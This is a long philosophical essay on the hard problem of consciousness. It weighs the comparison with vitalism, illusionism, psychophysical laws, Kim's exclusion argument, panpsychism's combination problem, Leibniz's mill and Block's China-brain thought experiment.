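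Churchland also objects to arguments that start from what we can't imagine. In *The Hornswoggle Problem* (Churchland, 1996), she says that when little is known about a subject, our failure to imagine a mechanism is a fact about our psychology, and we can learn nothing interesting about the world from it. One of her targets was the philosopher Colin McGinn, who thinks that human beings may never be able to understand consciousness. In The New York Review of Books, he called a later version of her charge "garbled", because some kinds of knowledge do follow from ignorance. He has a point, since we can sometimes learn what a method can't do by studying why it keeps failing. He and Churchland disagree about whether neuroscience is in that position.

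Chalmers also argues that the usual kind of explanation should fall short because it explains functions, and experience does not seem to be a function. He could be wrong, but his argument relies on more than a failure of imagination, so more examples of people who lacked imagination won't refute it.

Others argue that the problem can't be solved. Shermer (2026), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is an Insoluble One*, says that we could only know what it is like to be a dolphin by becoming one, and would then no longer be human. That might stop us from having a dolphin's experiences, but it needn't stop us from explaining why dolphins have any, just as biologists have explained a good deal about how bacteria divide without having to undergo the process.

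### What real vitalists were puzzled about

Chalmers's second reply is that historical vitalists doubted whether a physical system could grow, reproduce or organise itself, rather than granting that it could and then asking why it was also alive. He thinks it is "no accident" that Dennett had to invent his vitalist.

LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, looked at what vitalists had actually claimed, and mostly agrees with Chalmers. He was answering John Searle, a philosopher who rejected Dennett's view of consciousness but shared his optimism about the comparison. Searle thought that once we understood enough about how the brain works, it would seem no more mysterious that brains are conscious than that bodies are alive. LaPorte found that "vitalism" had been a name for several different claims, with different fates:

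| Claim | A defender | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Only living tissue can make organic chemicals | Jöns Jakob Berzelius | Chemists made them from inorganic materials |
| Fermentation requires living organisms | Louis Pasteur | Eduard Buchner fermented sugar with yeast juice that contained no living cells |
| Digestion needs a vital force to regulate it | Justus Liebig | Nobody found the force |
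| Something immaterial guides the growth of an embryo | Hans Driesch | Biologists found genes and chemical signals that guide it |
| Consciousness belongs to an immaterial life spirit | L. R. Wheeler | Philosophers still argue about dualism |
| Biology is more than applied physics and chemistry | Claude Bernard | Many biologists and philosophers still agree |

The claim about organic chemicals took decades to refute. Friedrich Wöhler made urea in 1828 by heating ammonia with cyanate, and textbooks often say this ended vitalism. But Berzelius decided that urea could not be a full organic compound. Wöhler had also obtained his cyanate from animal horn, so life might still have contributed something. Hermann Kolbe removed that doubt in 1845 by making acetic acid from purely inorganic materials.

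Driesch had a better reason for his vitalism than people usually assume. Wilhelm Roux had killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo and found that the other grew into half an embryo, as if each cell were half of a machine. In 1891 Driesch separated the two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete, smaller sea urchin. He could not see how a machine could be cut in two and leave two whole machines, so he proposed an immaterial "entelechy" that directs development. We now know that each cell carries a full set of genes and responds to its neighbours. Roux had left the dead cell attached, and when a later experimenter removed it, the surviving frog cell could also form a whole embryo.

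All of this supports Chalmers. Driesch wanted to know what made an embryo develop as a whole, and the discovery of a mechanism that did this fully answered his question. According to LaPorte, these vitalists asked whether the necessary mechanisms exist, whereas the hard problem is to explain how any mechanism could be enough for experience.

Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, disagrees, arguing that Dennett's comparison has merit and that we should be sceptical. The best evidence for his view comes from an earlier period. *Vitalistic Approaches to Life in Early Modern England* (2015) discusses six seventeenth-century vitalists who agreed on little except that life was irreducible. Henry More, Ralph Cudworth and Nehemiah Grew were dualists, while Francis Glisson, Margaret Cavendish and Anne Conway thought there was only one kind of created substance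 and that it was alive.

Cudworth fits Chalmers's description. He did not think matter could organise itself well enough to form plants and animals, so he believed that an immaterial agent, a "plastic nature", shapes them without being aware of what it does. Grew, a botanist whom Garrett had studied in an earlier article, is more like Dennett's vitalist. In a book of 1701, Grew wrote that the parts of a watch are no more alive when put together properly than when they lie in a heap. Adding a nerve to the ear and a brain to the nerve, he said, only adds body to body, and no amount of this will produce life. He seems to think that no machinery, however good, could be alive, and he does not name a task that it is too crude to perform.

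So Chalmers goes too far when he says that life never had a hard problem. But Grew's example is an ear, and he thinks it lacks, among other things, the ability to hear. For him and many of his contemporaries, "life" covered sensation as well as growth and reproduction. At least part of what he thought mechanism would leave out was therefore experience. Biologists have explained the rest of what "life" covered but not experience, and we no longer use the word for it.

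The same division appears later. In 1939, Wheeler still used consciousness as one of his main arguments for vitalism. In a chapter of Normandin and Wolfe's *Vitalism and the Scientific Image in Post-Enlightenment Life Science, 1800–2010* (2013), Garrett himself notes that many early twentieth-century biologists who were materialists about life conceded that the mind was a different problem. These biologists were confident that biology would need no vital force, and they had every reason to say the same of consciousness if they thought the two cases were alike.

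### What became of the concept of life

Although biologists explained what living things do, they never agreed on what life is. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, calls this a "partial deflation" of the concept. Living things maintain themselves by using energy and raw materials, and they reproduce and evolve. Biologists have theories of each activity, and he thinks it is pointless to ask which one is life. The tobacco mosaic virus evolves but has no metabolism. If we know this and still can't decide whether to call it alive, we are not missing a fact about the virus. Dupré (2025), in *The meaning of 'life'*, doubts that life will ever have a strict definition, because living things are processes that pass through very different stages and depend on one another.

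McGill University's *When the History of Science Sheds Light on the Philosophy of Mind* suggests that people may stop asking what consciousness is once they can tell its components apart. This has already happened to some extent. Neuroscientists study wakefulness, attention, memory and self-awareness separately, and few would insist that one of them is the real consciousness. But asking whether a squid that has lost an arm feels pain is different from asking whether a virus is alive. Godfrey-Smith says he wonders whether damage feels like anything to a squid, but he doesn't regard this as wondering whether squid are conscious. He is willing to let the word "consciousness" become vague, but the question about pain still seems to have an answer we don't know.

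Godfrey-Smith doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless. In the eighteenth century, Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. If we walked around inside, he said, we would see parts pushing one another and nothing that could explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that a living cell is nothing like a mill. Water molecules hit each large molecule in it trillions of times per second, and the cell gets things done by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Since we find such processes hard to picture, we should not trust our feeling that they could never add up to an experience.

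This is a good reason to distrust Leibniz's picture, and perhaps to be less sure about zombies. But an exact account of how the molecules move would still describe only structure and function.

In *Being You* (2021), the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that biologists made progress by explaining the properties of living things one at a time, without first settling what life was. He proposes that neuroscientists approach experience the same way, by explaining, predicting and controlling particular features of it, such as the difference between seeing and imagining, or the feeling that one's body is one's own.

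In one experiment, Keisuke Suzuki, Seth and colleagues showed people a virtual image of a hand that turned slightly red and back again. People were more inclined to feel that the hand was theirs when it changed in time with their heartbeat than when it changed out of time. This suggests that the brain determines what belongs to the body partly by comparing what we see with signals from inside the body. If so, we understand something about the feeling of ownership, and we can strengthen or weaken that feeling by changing the timing.

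Seth hopes that the hard problem will seem less pressing as such explanations accumulate, and may eventually disappear. He could be right, and his programme is worth pursuing even if he isn't. But the experiment explains why people have one experience and not another, given that they have experiences at all. In biology, explaining the properties of life one by one left no further property to explain. Here we might explain ownership, colour and pain in the same way and still not know why people have any experiences. Those explanations would fit equally well in a world with psychophysical laws.

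### Illusionism

Dennett would say that he takes nothing for granted. When he examines his own consciousness, he finds delight, foreboding, memories that move him to tears and an inability to keep more than a few things in mind. He thinks that all of these are functions or dispositions to perform them. Without them, he finds only what he calls a "weird conviction", in some people, that there is a further quality that cannot be described.

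Chalmers replies with an analogy from Gregg Rosenberg. Colours have hue, saturation and brightness. If we removed a colour's hue, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour would remain, but it would not follow that colour is only hue. Similarly, experience might be impossible without certain functions and still be more than those functions.

Dennett's second argument is that Chalmers has no independent evidence for treating experience as fundamental. He compares Chalmers to someone who notices that some things are cute and proposes to add cuteness to physics, alongside mass and charge. Vitalists at least had independent facts, such as growth and metabolism, that their vital force was supposed to explain. Chalmers answers that experience is itself one of the facts a theory has to explain, not something he introduced to explain other facts. He argues that asking for independent evidence of it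 already assumes that only functions need explaining.

The argument from vitalism supports neither Dennett nor Chalmers at this point. To hold that consciousness is like life in the relevant way, Dennett has to deny that experience, as Chalmers understands it, exists. He does deny it, a position the philosopher Keith Frankish has named illusionism.

In a 2016 paper, Frankish defined illusionism as the view that our experiences do not really have qualitative, "what it's like" properties, but that introspection represents them as having such properties. Illusionists agree that people see tomatoes, feel pain in the sense that injuries make them suffer and cry out, and know a good deal about their own minds. They deny that these states have a private, indescribable quality beyond what the states do. Frankish replaces the hard problem with the task of explaining why we are so sure that our experiences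 have this quality. Chalmers calls this task the meta-problem of consciousness. Both think scientists can study it with their usual methods, because making a judgement is something a brain does.

A simplified example shows what such an explanation might look like. One early step in colour vision compares the cones most sensitive to long wavelengths with those most sensitive to medium ones. Call their responses L and M, and suppose that the part of the brain that makes judgements about colour only receives the difference:

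signal = L − M

The signal is 0.3 if L is 0.7 and M is 0.4, and also if L is 0.6 and M is 0.3. The judging part cannot recover L and M from this number, or detect that a subtraction took place. It can tell that one signal is larger than another, so a person can say that one red is stronger than another. But the person cannot say what red consists of. We would expect them to say that red is a simple quality and that you have to see it to know what it is like.

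Paul Churchland (2011) uses the phrase "qualitative simples" for the qualities that philosophers have thought immune to the kind of reduction that worked for light and water. These qualities may seem simple, even if they aren't, because we can't see the inputs that produce them, just as we can't see a light meter's inputs when it displays only their average. But hidden inputs alone don't explain why anyone would think the qualities are more than physical, since the light meter has hidden inputs and no such belief.

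The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has tried to fill this gap. He proposes that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention to help control it, and that the model leaves out neurons and synapses because they aren't useful for that purpose. When people consult the model, they find a description of something that grasps objects but has no physical parts, and they call it awareness. Researchers can test whether the brain has such a model, and whether damage to it changes what people say about their awareness. If the theory is correct, it would explain much of what people say about consciousness, including some of what philosophers say.

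### Whether experience could be an illusion

Illusionism holds that experience is an illusion. Many people think this contradicts itself, because an illusion of experience would itself be an experience. When a straight stick looks bent because half of it is under water, for example, we still have the experience of seeing it as bent. The objection relies on Kripke's point that whatever feels like pain is pain.

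Illusionists answer that "seem" has two meanings. It can mean that we have a certain experience, or that we represent something as being so and are inclined to believe it. A computer program that finds edges in photographs might wrongly classify a straight stick in water as bent, but few of us would say that the stick looks bent to the program. When illusionists say that we seem to have qualitative experiences, they mean that our brains represent us as having them and that we judge accordingly, not that we have an experience of having experiences.

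This answer removes the contradiction, but it doesn't make the view easy to believe. We can take the stick out of the water and see our mistake, but we can't even imagine finding out that we were wrong about experience. The philosopher François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, has argued that the theory must explain why this illusion is so much stronger than any other. Chalmers thinks we can reject illusionism simply because people sometimes feel pain, and nobody would if it were true. Frankish can reply that people do feel pain in the functional sense. Most of us would say that this isn't the sense we care about when we have toothache, and the illusionist will answer that our brains are bound to make us say so.

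Another argument for illusionism doesn't depend on anyone's introspection. Suppose neuroscientists could explain everything we say and believe about experience by describing neurons, without mentioning experience. We would then hold the same beliefs whether or not we had experiences, so those beliefs would be poor evidence that we have experiences. Similarly, if I learned that a hypnotist had made me believe it was raining, I would want independent evidence that it was.

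The argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks experience is something extra that has no effect on the brain. Chalmers, who takes that possibility seriously, replies that we are directly acquainted with our experiences and don't infer them from our own behaviour. But a zombie would say this too. A physicalist who identifies experience with a brain process has a better reply. If pain is one of the brain processes that make us say "that hurts", then a neural explanation of why we say it already includes pain, under another name. In that case, we wouldn't have the same beliefs without the experience. Explaining our judgements therefore doesn't establish illusionism, because the explanation might include the experiences they are about.

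### What is left of the comparison

The history of vitalism supports some modest conclusions. People have often been sure that no mechanism could do something and turned out to be wrong, so our inability to imagine how neurons could produce experience is weak evidence that they don't. Explaining the features of experience one by one is a sensible way to work. "Consciousness" may well split into several concepts, as "life" did, with no fact about which is the real one.

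The history of vitalism doesn't support the prediction that nothing about consciousness will remain unexplained. Biologists defeated vitalism by finding out how organisms perform their functions, but they did not answer vitalists' worries about sensation. To extend their success to consciousness, we would first have to agree that experience is a matter of functions, or that our belief in anything more is a mistake. Illusionists have offered a coherent account of how such a mistake could arise, and the neuroscience of our judgements about experience will show whether the details are right. But illusionism is a theory about the brain and needs its own evidence, since biologists could explain how bacteria divide without treating life as an illusion.

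## Extra laws of nature, or experience in the parts

Someone who thinks that experience is real and that nobody could deduce it from physics has two main options. One is to add laws of nature that link brain states to experiences. The other is to suppose that matter has some simple kind of experience before it becomes part of a brain.

### What a psychophysical law would say

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, Broad pictured the world as a series of orders, such as particles, chemical compounds and living bodies. He thought basic laws, which he called "trans-ordinal", might connect one order with the next. One of his examples was a possible law that any body with the right chemical make-up and structure can reproduce. Biologists have since explained reproduction by base pairing and other chemistry, so they don't need such a law. Broad had allowed for this, since he thought an apparent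 trans-ordinal law about how things move might always reflect our ignorance of their microscopic structure.

He did not think this could happen to laws about qualities such as the smell of ammonia. He said that even a "mathematical archangel" who could see atoms and do any calculation could not predict that smell. Broad added that we can describe a movement nobody has ever seen by giving its direction and speed, but nobody could form the idea of sky-blue by thinking about colour in general or about other shades. This may go slightly too far, since David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade. But Hume's observer already knows what blue looks like, so the example does not show that an archangel who had never smelled anything could predict a smell.

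Chalmers calls laws of this kind psychophysical. They would let us infer an experience from a physical state, ideally by a formula. In 1860 the physicist Gustav Fechner proposed one for the strength of a sensation, S:

S = k log(I/I₀)

I is the intensity of a stimulus such as a light, I₀ is the faintest intensity a person can detect, and k is a constant. If k is 1 and the logarithm is base 10, a light ten times as strong as I₀ produces a sensation of strength 1. A sensation of strength 2 requires a light 100 times as strong as I₀, and a sensation of strength 3 requires one 1,000 times as strong. Later researchers found that other formulas often fit better, but Fechner's shows how the search for a basic law might go.

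His formula cannot be a basic law, because light affects experience only through the eye and brain. If the response of certain neurons, R, is also proportional to log(I/I₀), the psychophysical law could be S = aR, where a is another constant, and ordinary biology would explain the logarithm. To test this, researchers could change R with a drug or an electric current while keeping the light the same, and ask people whether it looks brighter. Broad recommended the same procedure for chemistry, changing one ingredient of a compound while keeping its structure fixed. Through such tests, researchers would gradually remove from the law the neural details that make no difference to experience.

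The procedure relies on people's reports to measure S, and each of us can directly check only our own case. The results would also fit the view that the sensation is identical with the neural response, so people who prefer a law to an identity must rely on arguments like those about Mary and zombies.

If those arguments are right, the law is basic, because no physical law entails it. Chalmers compares experience to space and time, which physicists do not explain by anything simpler. In 1959 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that the basic laws we know are about simple things, whereas a psychophysical law would have to link a sensation to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons. Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, suggests that the basic law might instead link experience to information, a much simpler notion. But many simple systems carry information, so this answer makes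 it harder to say why only brains should have experiences.

### The exclusion argument

Suppose a woman burns her hand on a stove, feels pain, and puts her hand under the cold tap. If the pain is something over and above her brain activity, did it help to move her hand? Kim argued that it could not have done. His exclusion argument shows that four plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. Experiences have physical effects. The pain makes her move her hand to the tap.
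2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Her muscles contract because of signals from her brain, which have earlier physical causes of their own.
3. Physical effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes. Two stones may hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, but it would be strange if everything we did were like that.
4. Experiences are not physical.

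Her neural activity was enough to move her hand, according to the second claim. If the pain also moved it, as the first claim requires, then the fourth claim implies that the movement had a second, unnecessary cause. This would happen every time anyone acted because of an experience, which the third claim rules out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to effects within the mind. If the pain makes the woman anxious, her anxiety depends on a brain state, which the brain state behind the pain was already enough to cause. So on this argument, the pain does not cause even her anxiety.

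| Position | Claim it gives up | Why the woman's hand moves |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of experience and brain process | 4 | The pain is the neural activity, so there is only one cause |
| Epiphenomenalism | 1 | The neural activity causes both the movement and the pain, and the pain does nothing |
| Downward causation | 2 | The neural activity would not have been enough without the pain |
| Overdetermination | 3 | The pain and the neural activity would each have been enough |

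Illusionists avoid the problem in another way, because they deny that there is any experience beyond what the brain does.

Some physicalists accept a harmless kind of overdetermination. A program and a processor both explain why a computer prints a page, but the program works only through the processor, so the overlap is not a coincidence. This reply is much less useful to someone who believes in psychophysical laws. If those laws stopped holding, the neural activity would still move the woman's hand in the same way, so the pain is not needed for the movement.

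### Experience without effects

Chalmers does not dispute the second claim, and in 1996 he had some sympathy for epiphenomenalism, the view that brain activity causes experiences but experiences cause nothing. This view has the advantage of requiring no change to physics or neuroscience. But if epiphenomenalism were true, our beliefs about experience would be poor evidence for experience, which is the problem raised by the argument for illusionism.

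A second difficulty, which William James raised in the nineteenth century, is that epiphenomenalists have to regard it as luck that harmful things mostly hurt. Natural selection can favour an animal only for what it does. If feelings have no effects, a psychophysical law that made burns feel pleasant would leave us avoiding stoves just as we do now.

Frank Jackson, who accepted epiphenomenalism when he wrote about Mary, replied that evolution produces useless by-products. A polar bear's coat is heavy because warm coats are heavy, although the weight does not help the bear. This explains how a useless by-product can exist, but not why it should match the animal's interests so well, which was James's question.

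### What downward causation would do to neurons

Someone who gives up the second claim has to say that physical causes are sometimes not enough. We can add this to the rule for the threshold unit. Let d be the contribution of experience, over and above every physical influence on the cell. The unit then fires if

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + d ≥ θ.

If the threshold is 10 and the inputs add up to 9, an ordinary unit does not fire. If d is 1.5, it does. Real neurons are more complicated, but the prediction is the same. In a conscious brain, some neurons should fire when a complete physical account of the cell and its surroundings implies that they won't, or fail to fire when it implies that they will. Rosas and colleagues' statistical kind of downward causation does not imply this, because their large-scale feature never adds anything to the physical causes.

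An experimenter could record the currents that reach a neuron in an awake animal, inject the same currents into a similar cell in a slice of brain tissue, and compare the spikes. Neurons respond consistently enough to make this worth trying. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into cells in slices of rat cortex, and the cells repeated many of their spikes to within about a millisecond. The comparison would be difficult, because a waking brain also releases chemicals and produces electric fields that affect the cell. Unexplained activity would not be enough by itself to show an extra law of nature, because a simple model such as Lynn's leaves some activity unexplained anyway.

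Downward causation does not contradict the general form of physical laws. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the basic equations of physics take forces or energies as inputs, and a new force could be one more input. Physicists have added forces before, such as the weak nuclear force, when they found evidence for them. In 1992, Brian McLaughlin wrote that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for a force that appears only in complex arrangements. Neuroscientists still explain spikes by the flow of ions through channels, with no term for experience. Few have looked for such a term, so the lack of evidence is a reason to doubt downward causation but does not refute it.

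Even a positive result would be ambiguous. Chalmers points out that physicists could respond by proposing a complicated new law about how particles behave in certain arrangements. Such a law might apply to brains without referring to experience. The experiment could therefore show that known physics is incomplete without showing that pain had any physical effect.

Chalmers thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find downward causation, if it exists. On some interpretations, a quantum system changes smoothly until someone measures it, and then jumps to one of several possible outcomes. Nobody knows exactly what counts as a measurement, and a few physicists have proposed that consciousness triggers the jump. But the standard theory gives the probability of each outcome. If the woman's pain triggered a jump without changing these probabilities, it is hard to see how the pain could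 make her reach for the tap.

### Whether brute emergence makes sense

Another objection to psychophysical laws is that they would not explain experience even if they were true. Nagel (1979), in *Panpsychism*, argues from four premises:

1. Living things consist entirely of matter.
2. Physical properties do not imply experiences.
3. Experiences are nevertheless properties of the organism, since it has no soul to have them instead.
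4. A complex system has no truly emergent properties. Apart from its relations to other things, all its properties follow from those of its parts and from how the parts affect one another.

It follows that the parts have some non-physical properties that imply experience when the parts combine in the right way. Nagel adds that any matter could end up in a brain. If we brought some from another galaxy and grew grass in it, a cow could eat the grass and a pregnant woman could drink the cow's milk. So all matter must have these properties.

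A believer in psychophysical laws rejects the fourth premise. Nagel defends it by saying that a real cause makes its effect happen. Given what heat and water are, water must boil when it gets hot enough. A diamond's carbon atoms and their arrangement determine its shape and weight, and their effects on other things explain its hardness and glitter. If we know only that a certain brain state always comes with pain, we have evidence that something makes it so, but we don't know what. Nagel concludes that if the link is just a basic law, experience has no causal explanation. He was also unenthusiastic about the alternative, panpsychism, which he added to a list of "hopelessly unacceptable solutions to the mind-body problem".

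In *Realistic Monism*, Strawson (2006) goes further and says that experience could not emerge from parts that have none. People often compare the emergence of experience to that of liquidity. No water molecule is liquid, but many together are, because they slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice. Strawson accepts this example and says that we can get liquidity from molecules as easily as a cricket team from eleven things that are not cricket teams. With water, we start with facts about shape, mass, charge and motion and end with more facts of the same sort, but with experience we would have to get from such facts to how something feels.

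He calls emergence brute if nothing about the parts makes the new property appear. He thinks brute emergence would be a miracle every time it happened. He adds that the idea is contradictory, because a miracle breaks a law of nature, while brute emergence is supposed to happen in a lawlike way. But a strong emergentist believes that the link between brains and experience is itself a law of nature, so experience arising from a brain would follow a law rather than break one. Broad saw nothing mysterious in such laws. Once we have found one, he said, we can use it to predict and control things, as we can with any other law.

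Strawson can reply that a basic law should not introduce something entirely new in complex things. He allows that the simplest things may have some properties for no further reason, so he does not demand endless explanation. His position rests on an intuition, which he calls unargued, that experience is too different from shape and motion to arise from them. Many people share this intuition, but it does not show that a basic law about complex systems is impossible. His argument is stronger against the view that experience is something new but physics needs no additional laws.

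### Panpsychism and what physics leaves out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* defines panpsychism as the view that mentality is fundamental and present throughout nature. This doesn't imply that every object is conscious. Strawson thinks the smallest constituents of matter have some kind of experience, but he rejects the idea that stones and tables do. A table could be like a crowd, which has no experience of its own although the people in it are conscious.

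The most influential version starts from a point about physics that Bertrand Russell and the astronomer Arthur Eddington made in the 1920s. Take the equation

force = mass × acceleration.

If we push two objects equally hard and one has twice the mass, it accelerates half as much. Mass also affects how strongly objects attract one another. Physics describes in detail what mass does, but not what mass is apart from what it does. According to Russellian monism, matter has a nature that underlies this behaviour, and that nature is either experience or something from which experience follows.

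Goff's *Russellian Monism* explains why the view appeals to people who dislike both dualism and ordinary physicalism. Russellian monists can agree that nobody could deduce experience from physics, because physics leaves out the nature of matter. But they don't need a second cause to explain why the woman moves her hand to the tap, because the neural activity moves it and the pain is part of what that activity is in itself. They therefore reject the fourth claim in Kim's argument, provided that "physical" covers the whole nature of matter and not just what physics describes.

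One objection is that mass may be nothing more than what it does. Russellian monists find it hard to believe that the world consists of behaviour with nothing that does the behaving, but physicists never need to mention anything beyond the behaviour. And if matter does have a hidden nature, it might have nothing to do with experience. Eddington answered that we know the nature of matter from the inside in one case, our own brains, and that it would be "rather silly" to assume that the rest of matter is incompatible with thought and then wonder where thought comes from. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know that atoms have no experience, but it is weak evidence that they do, because brains are a tiny and unusual sample of matter.

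### How many subjects could make one

If the particles in a brain have experiences, a panpsychist still has to explain how they add up to a person's experience, which is known as the combination problem. In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers quotes William James's classic statement of the problem. If twelve men stand close together and each thinks as hard as he can of one word of a sentence, nobody thinks the whole sentence. James said that if a hundred feelings came together and a 101st appeared that belonged to the whole group, it would be a completely new fact. A "curious physical law" might make it appear, but nobody could deduce it from the first hundred.

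Chalmers turns this into an argument, following Goff:

1. If small subjects make up a person's experience without the help of extra laws, then the existence of those subjects, with their experiences, guarantees that there is a person who has experiences.
2. The existence of some subjects never guarantees the existence of another.
3. So small subjects do not make up a person's experience without the help of extra laws.

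To support the second premise, we can imagine a world in which every particle has the same experiences and the same position as in ours, but no person experiences anything. Chalmers calls the inhabitants panpsychist zombies. We originally wanted to know why neural activity should come with a person's experience, and almost the same question now applies to the experiences of particles. Strawson's example of eleven players making a team does not help, because a team is nothing more than players who play together, while a twelfth experience seems to be something more than eleven others. Coleman, in *Combination for Panpsychists*, concedes that an unexplained gap here is fatal if panpsychists offer to make the origin of minds clear.

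Chalmers describes two other parts of the problem, one about qualities and one about structure. Physicists recognise only a few basic properties, such as mass and charge, so on the Russellian view there should be only a few basic qualities of experience, yet people experience a huge variety of colours, sounds and smells. A screen makes millions of colours from three by mixing light, but no mixture of colours would give us the smell of ammonia. If experience is the inner nature of the brain's matter, we might also expect the two to have the same structure, but a patch of red looks smooth and uniform, and nothing in the brain is arranged like that.

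Panpsychists can reasonably reply that we know almost nothing about the experiences of particles, whereas we know what physical descriptions are like, which is partly why we doubt that they could ever imply an experience. Chalmers accepts that if we could grasp particles' experiences, their connection with our own might become obvious, so he considers the case against panpsychism weaker here than the case against physicalism. Mendelovici (2019), in *Panpsychism's Combination Problem Is a Problem for Everyone*, argues that other theories have similar problems, since they must also explain, for example, how seeing a dog and hearing it bark come together in one experience. This makes it more plausible that we are ignorant of how experiences combine, although the dog's appearance and its bark belong to one subject from the start.

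Several philosophers have tried to say how combination works:

- **Bonding.** Goff suggests that a special relation, phenomenal bonding, joins small subjects into a large one. Physics describes only the structure of relations such as distance, so one of them might have this hidden nature.
- **Fusion.** William Seager suggests that small subjects merge and cease to exist separately, somewhat as quantum particles can become entangled and have to be described as one system.
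- **Qualities without subjects.** Coleman proposes that the basic ingredients are qualities, such as redness, that nobody is aware of. There are then no small subjects to combine.

Chalmers tests the first proposal by supposing that when two subjects bond, their experiences occur together in one consciousness. If A bonds with B and B with C, and A must then also bond with C, the chain will soon extend far beyond the brain and form one enormous subject, provided that bonding depends on distance or causation. If each bonded pair instead forms a separate subject, 100 particles that all bond with one another form 4,950 pairs, none of which is a person. Bonding would have to stop at roughly the right boundary, and no basic physical relation seems to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism* adds that an adequate answer must specify the relation, and Siddharth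 (2021) argues that bonding does not answer the argument about subjects at all.

Fusion fits some quantum systems, but brains do not appear to have the stable, large-scale entanglement it would need. Coleman, in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, makes a good case that his proposal avoids the hardest part of the problem, because it does not require subjects to combine. He still has to explain how a brain becomes aware of the qualities in it. In earlier work he suggested that awareness is functional. Chalmers raises the original difficulty again, objecting that we can imagine any function without awareness.

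Other philosophers start from a single universal consciousness and try to explain how it divides into individual ones. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), who defend a related view, admit in *Position* that they have to explain how living bodies become separate subjects. Chalmers thinks dividing one subject into many is as hard as combining many into one.

### Comparing the costs

A panpsychist can escape the combination problem by accepting James's curious law. Particles would then have experiences, and an extra law of nature would produce a person's experience when particles form a working brain. But the person's pain would again be something in addition to the particles and what they do, so Kim's argument would apply to it as it does to strong emergence. This panpsychist faces the problems of a psychophysical law and also posits a vast number of tiny experiences that nobody has detected.

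| | Psychophysical laws | Experience in the parts, without extra laws |
|---|---|---|
| Added to physics | Laws that link brain states to experiences | Experience, or something that implies it, in basic matter |
| Left unexplained | Why those laws hold | How the parts make up one person's experience |
| Effects of experience | None that behaviour needs, unless physical causes are sometimes not enough | The same as those of the matter whose nature it is |
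| Possible evidence | Correlations between brain states and reports, and perhaps unexpected spikes | The same correlations |

Panpsychism is therefore worth accepting only if combination needs no extra law. It would then explain both why there is experience and how experience affects what we do, which is more than psychophysical laws explain. But nobody has found a form of combination that works, and until someone does, panpsychists have moved the unexplained step from neurons to particles. Psychophysical laws also leave a step unexplained, but they could help us predict which experience goes with which brain state.

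Neuroscience is just as important under either position. A person's brain contains nearly the same particles in dreamless sleep as it does a few minutes later, when she wakes up and sees the room. If all those particles have experiences, they presumably have them in both states, so the difference must come from what her neurons are doing. A psychophysical law would have to specify the same difference, including whether it depends only on the pattern of activity or also on the material that carries it.

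## Would the same organisation give the same experience?

To find out whether the material matters, we can imagine a brain's pattern of activity occurring in a different material. If experience depends only on how the parts affect one another, Levine's creatures with hydraulic nerves feel pain as we do, provided their valves interact as our neurons do. Two famous thought experiments seem to count against this view.

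### Inside the mill

Leibniz's enlarged thinking machine, in which a visitor finds only parts pushing one another, comes from section 17 of his *Monadology* (1714). According to Lodge, in *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, the mill is only an illustration, and the argument behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter, as the mechanists of Leibniz's day understood it, has only size, shape and motion.
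2. Nobody could explain perception in terms of size, shape and motion.
3. A body has only those properties that we could explain from its nature.
4. So matter of this kind does not perceive.

Most of Leibniz's opponents accepted the third line. Today, strong emergentists would reject it, as would physicalists who believe in identities that nobody can derive.

The visitor's failure to find a perception only weakly supports the second line. If we enlarged the four-unit memory network and walked around inside, we would see units switching one another on and off, but nothing that looked like a memory. We could discover the memory only by measuring the weights and working out what they do. Leibniz himself wrote in 1702 that being unable to conceive of something does not show that it is impossible if the difficulty is only one of imagination. Lodge suggests that Leibniz had a further reason for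 his conclusion, which was that perception unites many things in one, while a machine is always a collection of parts.

But a brain is also a collection of parts. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see cells releasing chemicals and ions crossing membranes but no experience, even though the brain's owner has experiences. The mill therefore illustrates the explanatory gap, but gives us no reason to think that a machine organised like a brain would lack experience.

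### A nation in place of a brain

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), aimed at the view that mental states are functional states. One version of this view describes a mind by a machine table, which lists what a system does and which state it enters next, for every combination of state and input. Block's simple example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

| Coin | If the machine is waiting for ten cents | If it is waiting for five more |
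|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Gives nothing, waits for five more | Gives a Coke, waits for ten |
| Dime (10 cents) | Gives a Coke, waits for ten | Gives a Coke and a nickel, waits for ten |

Four people could do this machine's work if each took one square of the table. Block supposes that a much larger table describes you, with signals in your sensory and motor nerves as the inputs and outputs. He gives each of a billion Chinese citizens one square and a two-way radio. Satellites display the current state to everyone. When the display and the incoming signal match a citizen's square, that citizen radios the right output to an artificial body and changes the display. For an hour, the body would respond to everything as you would. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be this system.

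Some readers object that the nation would be far too slow. Block replies that we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography, and we wouldn't deny that they had minds. Others object that the nation's parts already have minds. Block tests this by imagining tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. If you moved to their part of the universe and ate food made of these ships, your body would gradually become made of them too, but your synapses would work as before. Block thinks you would feel pain as much as ever.

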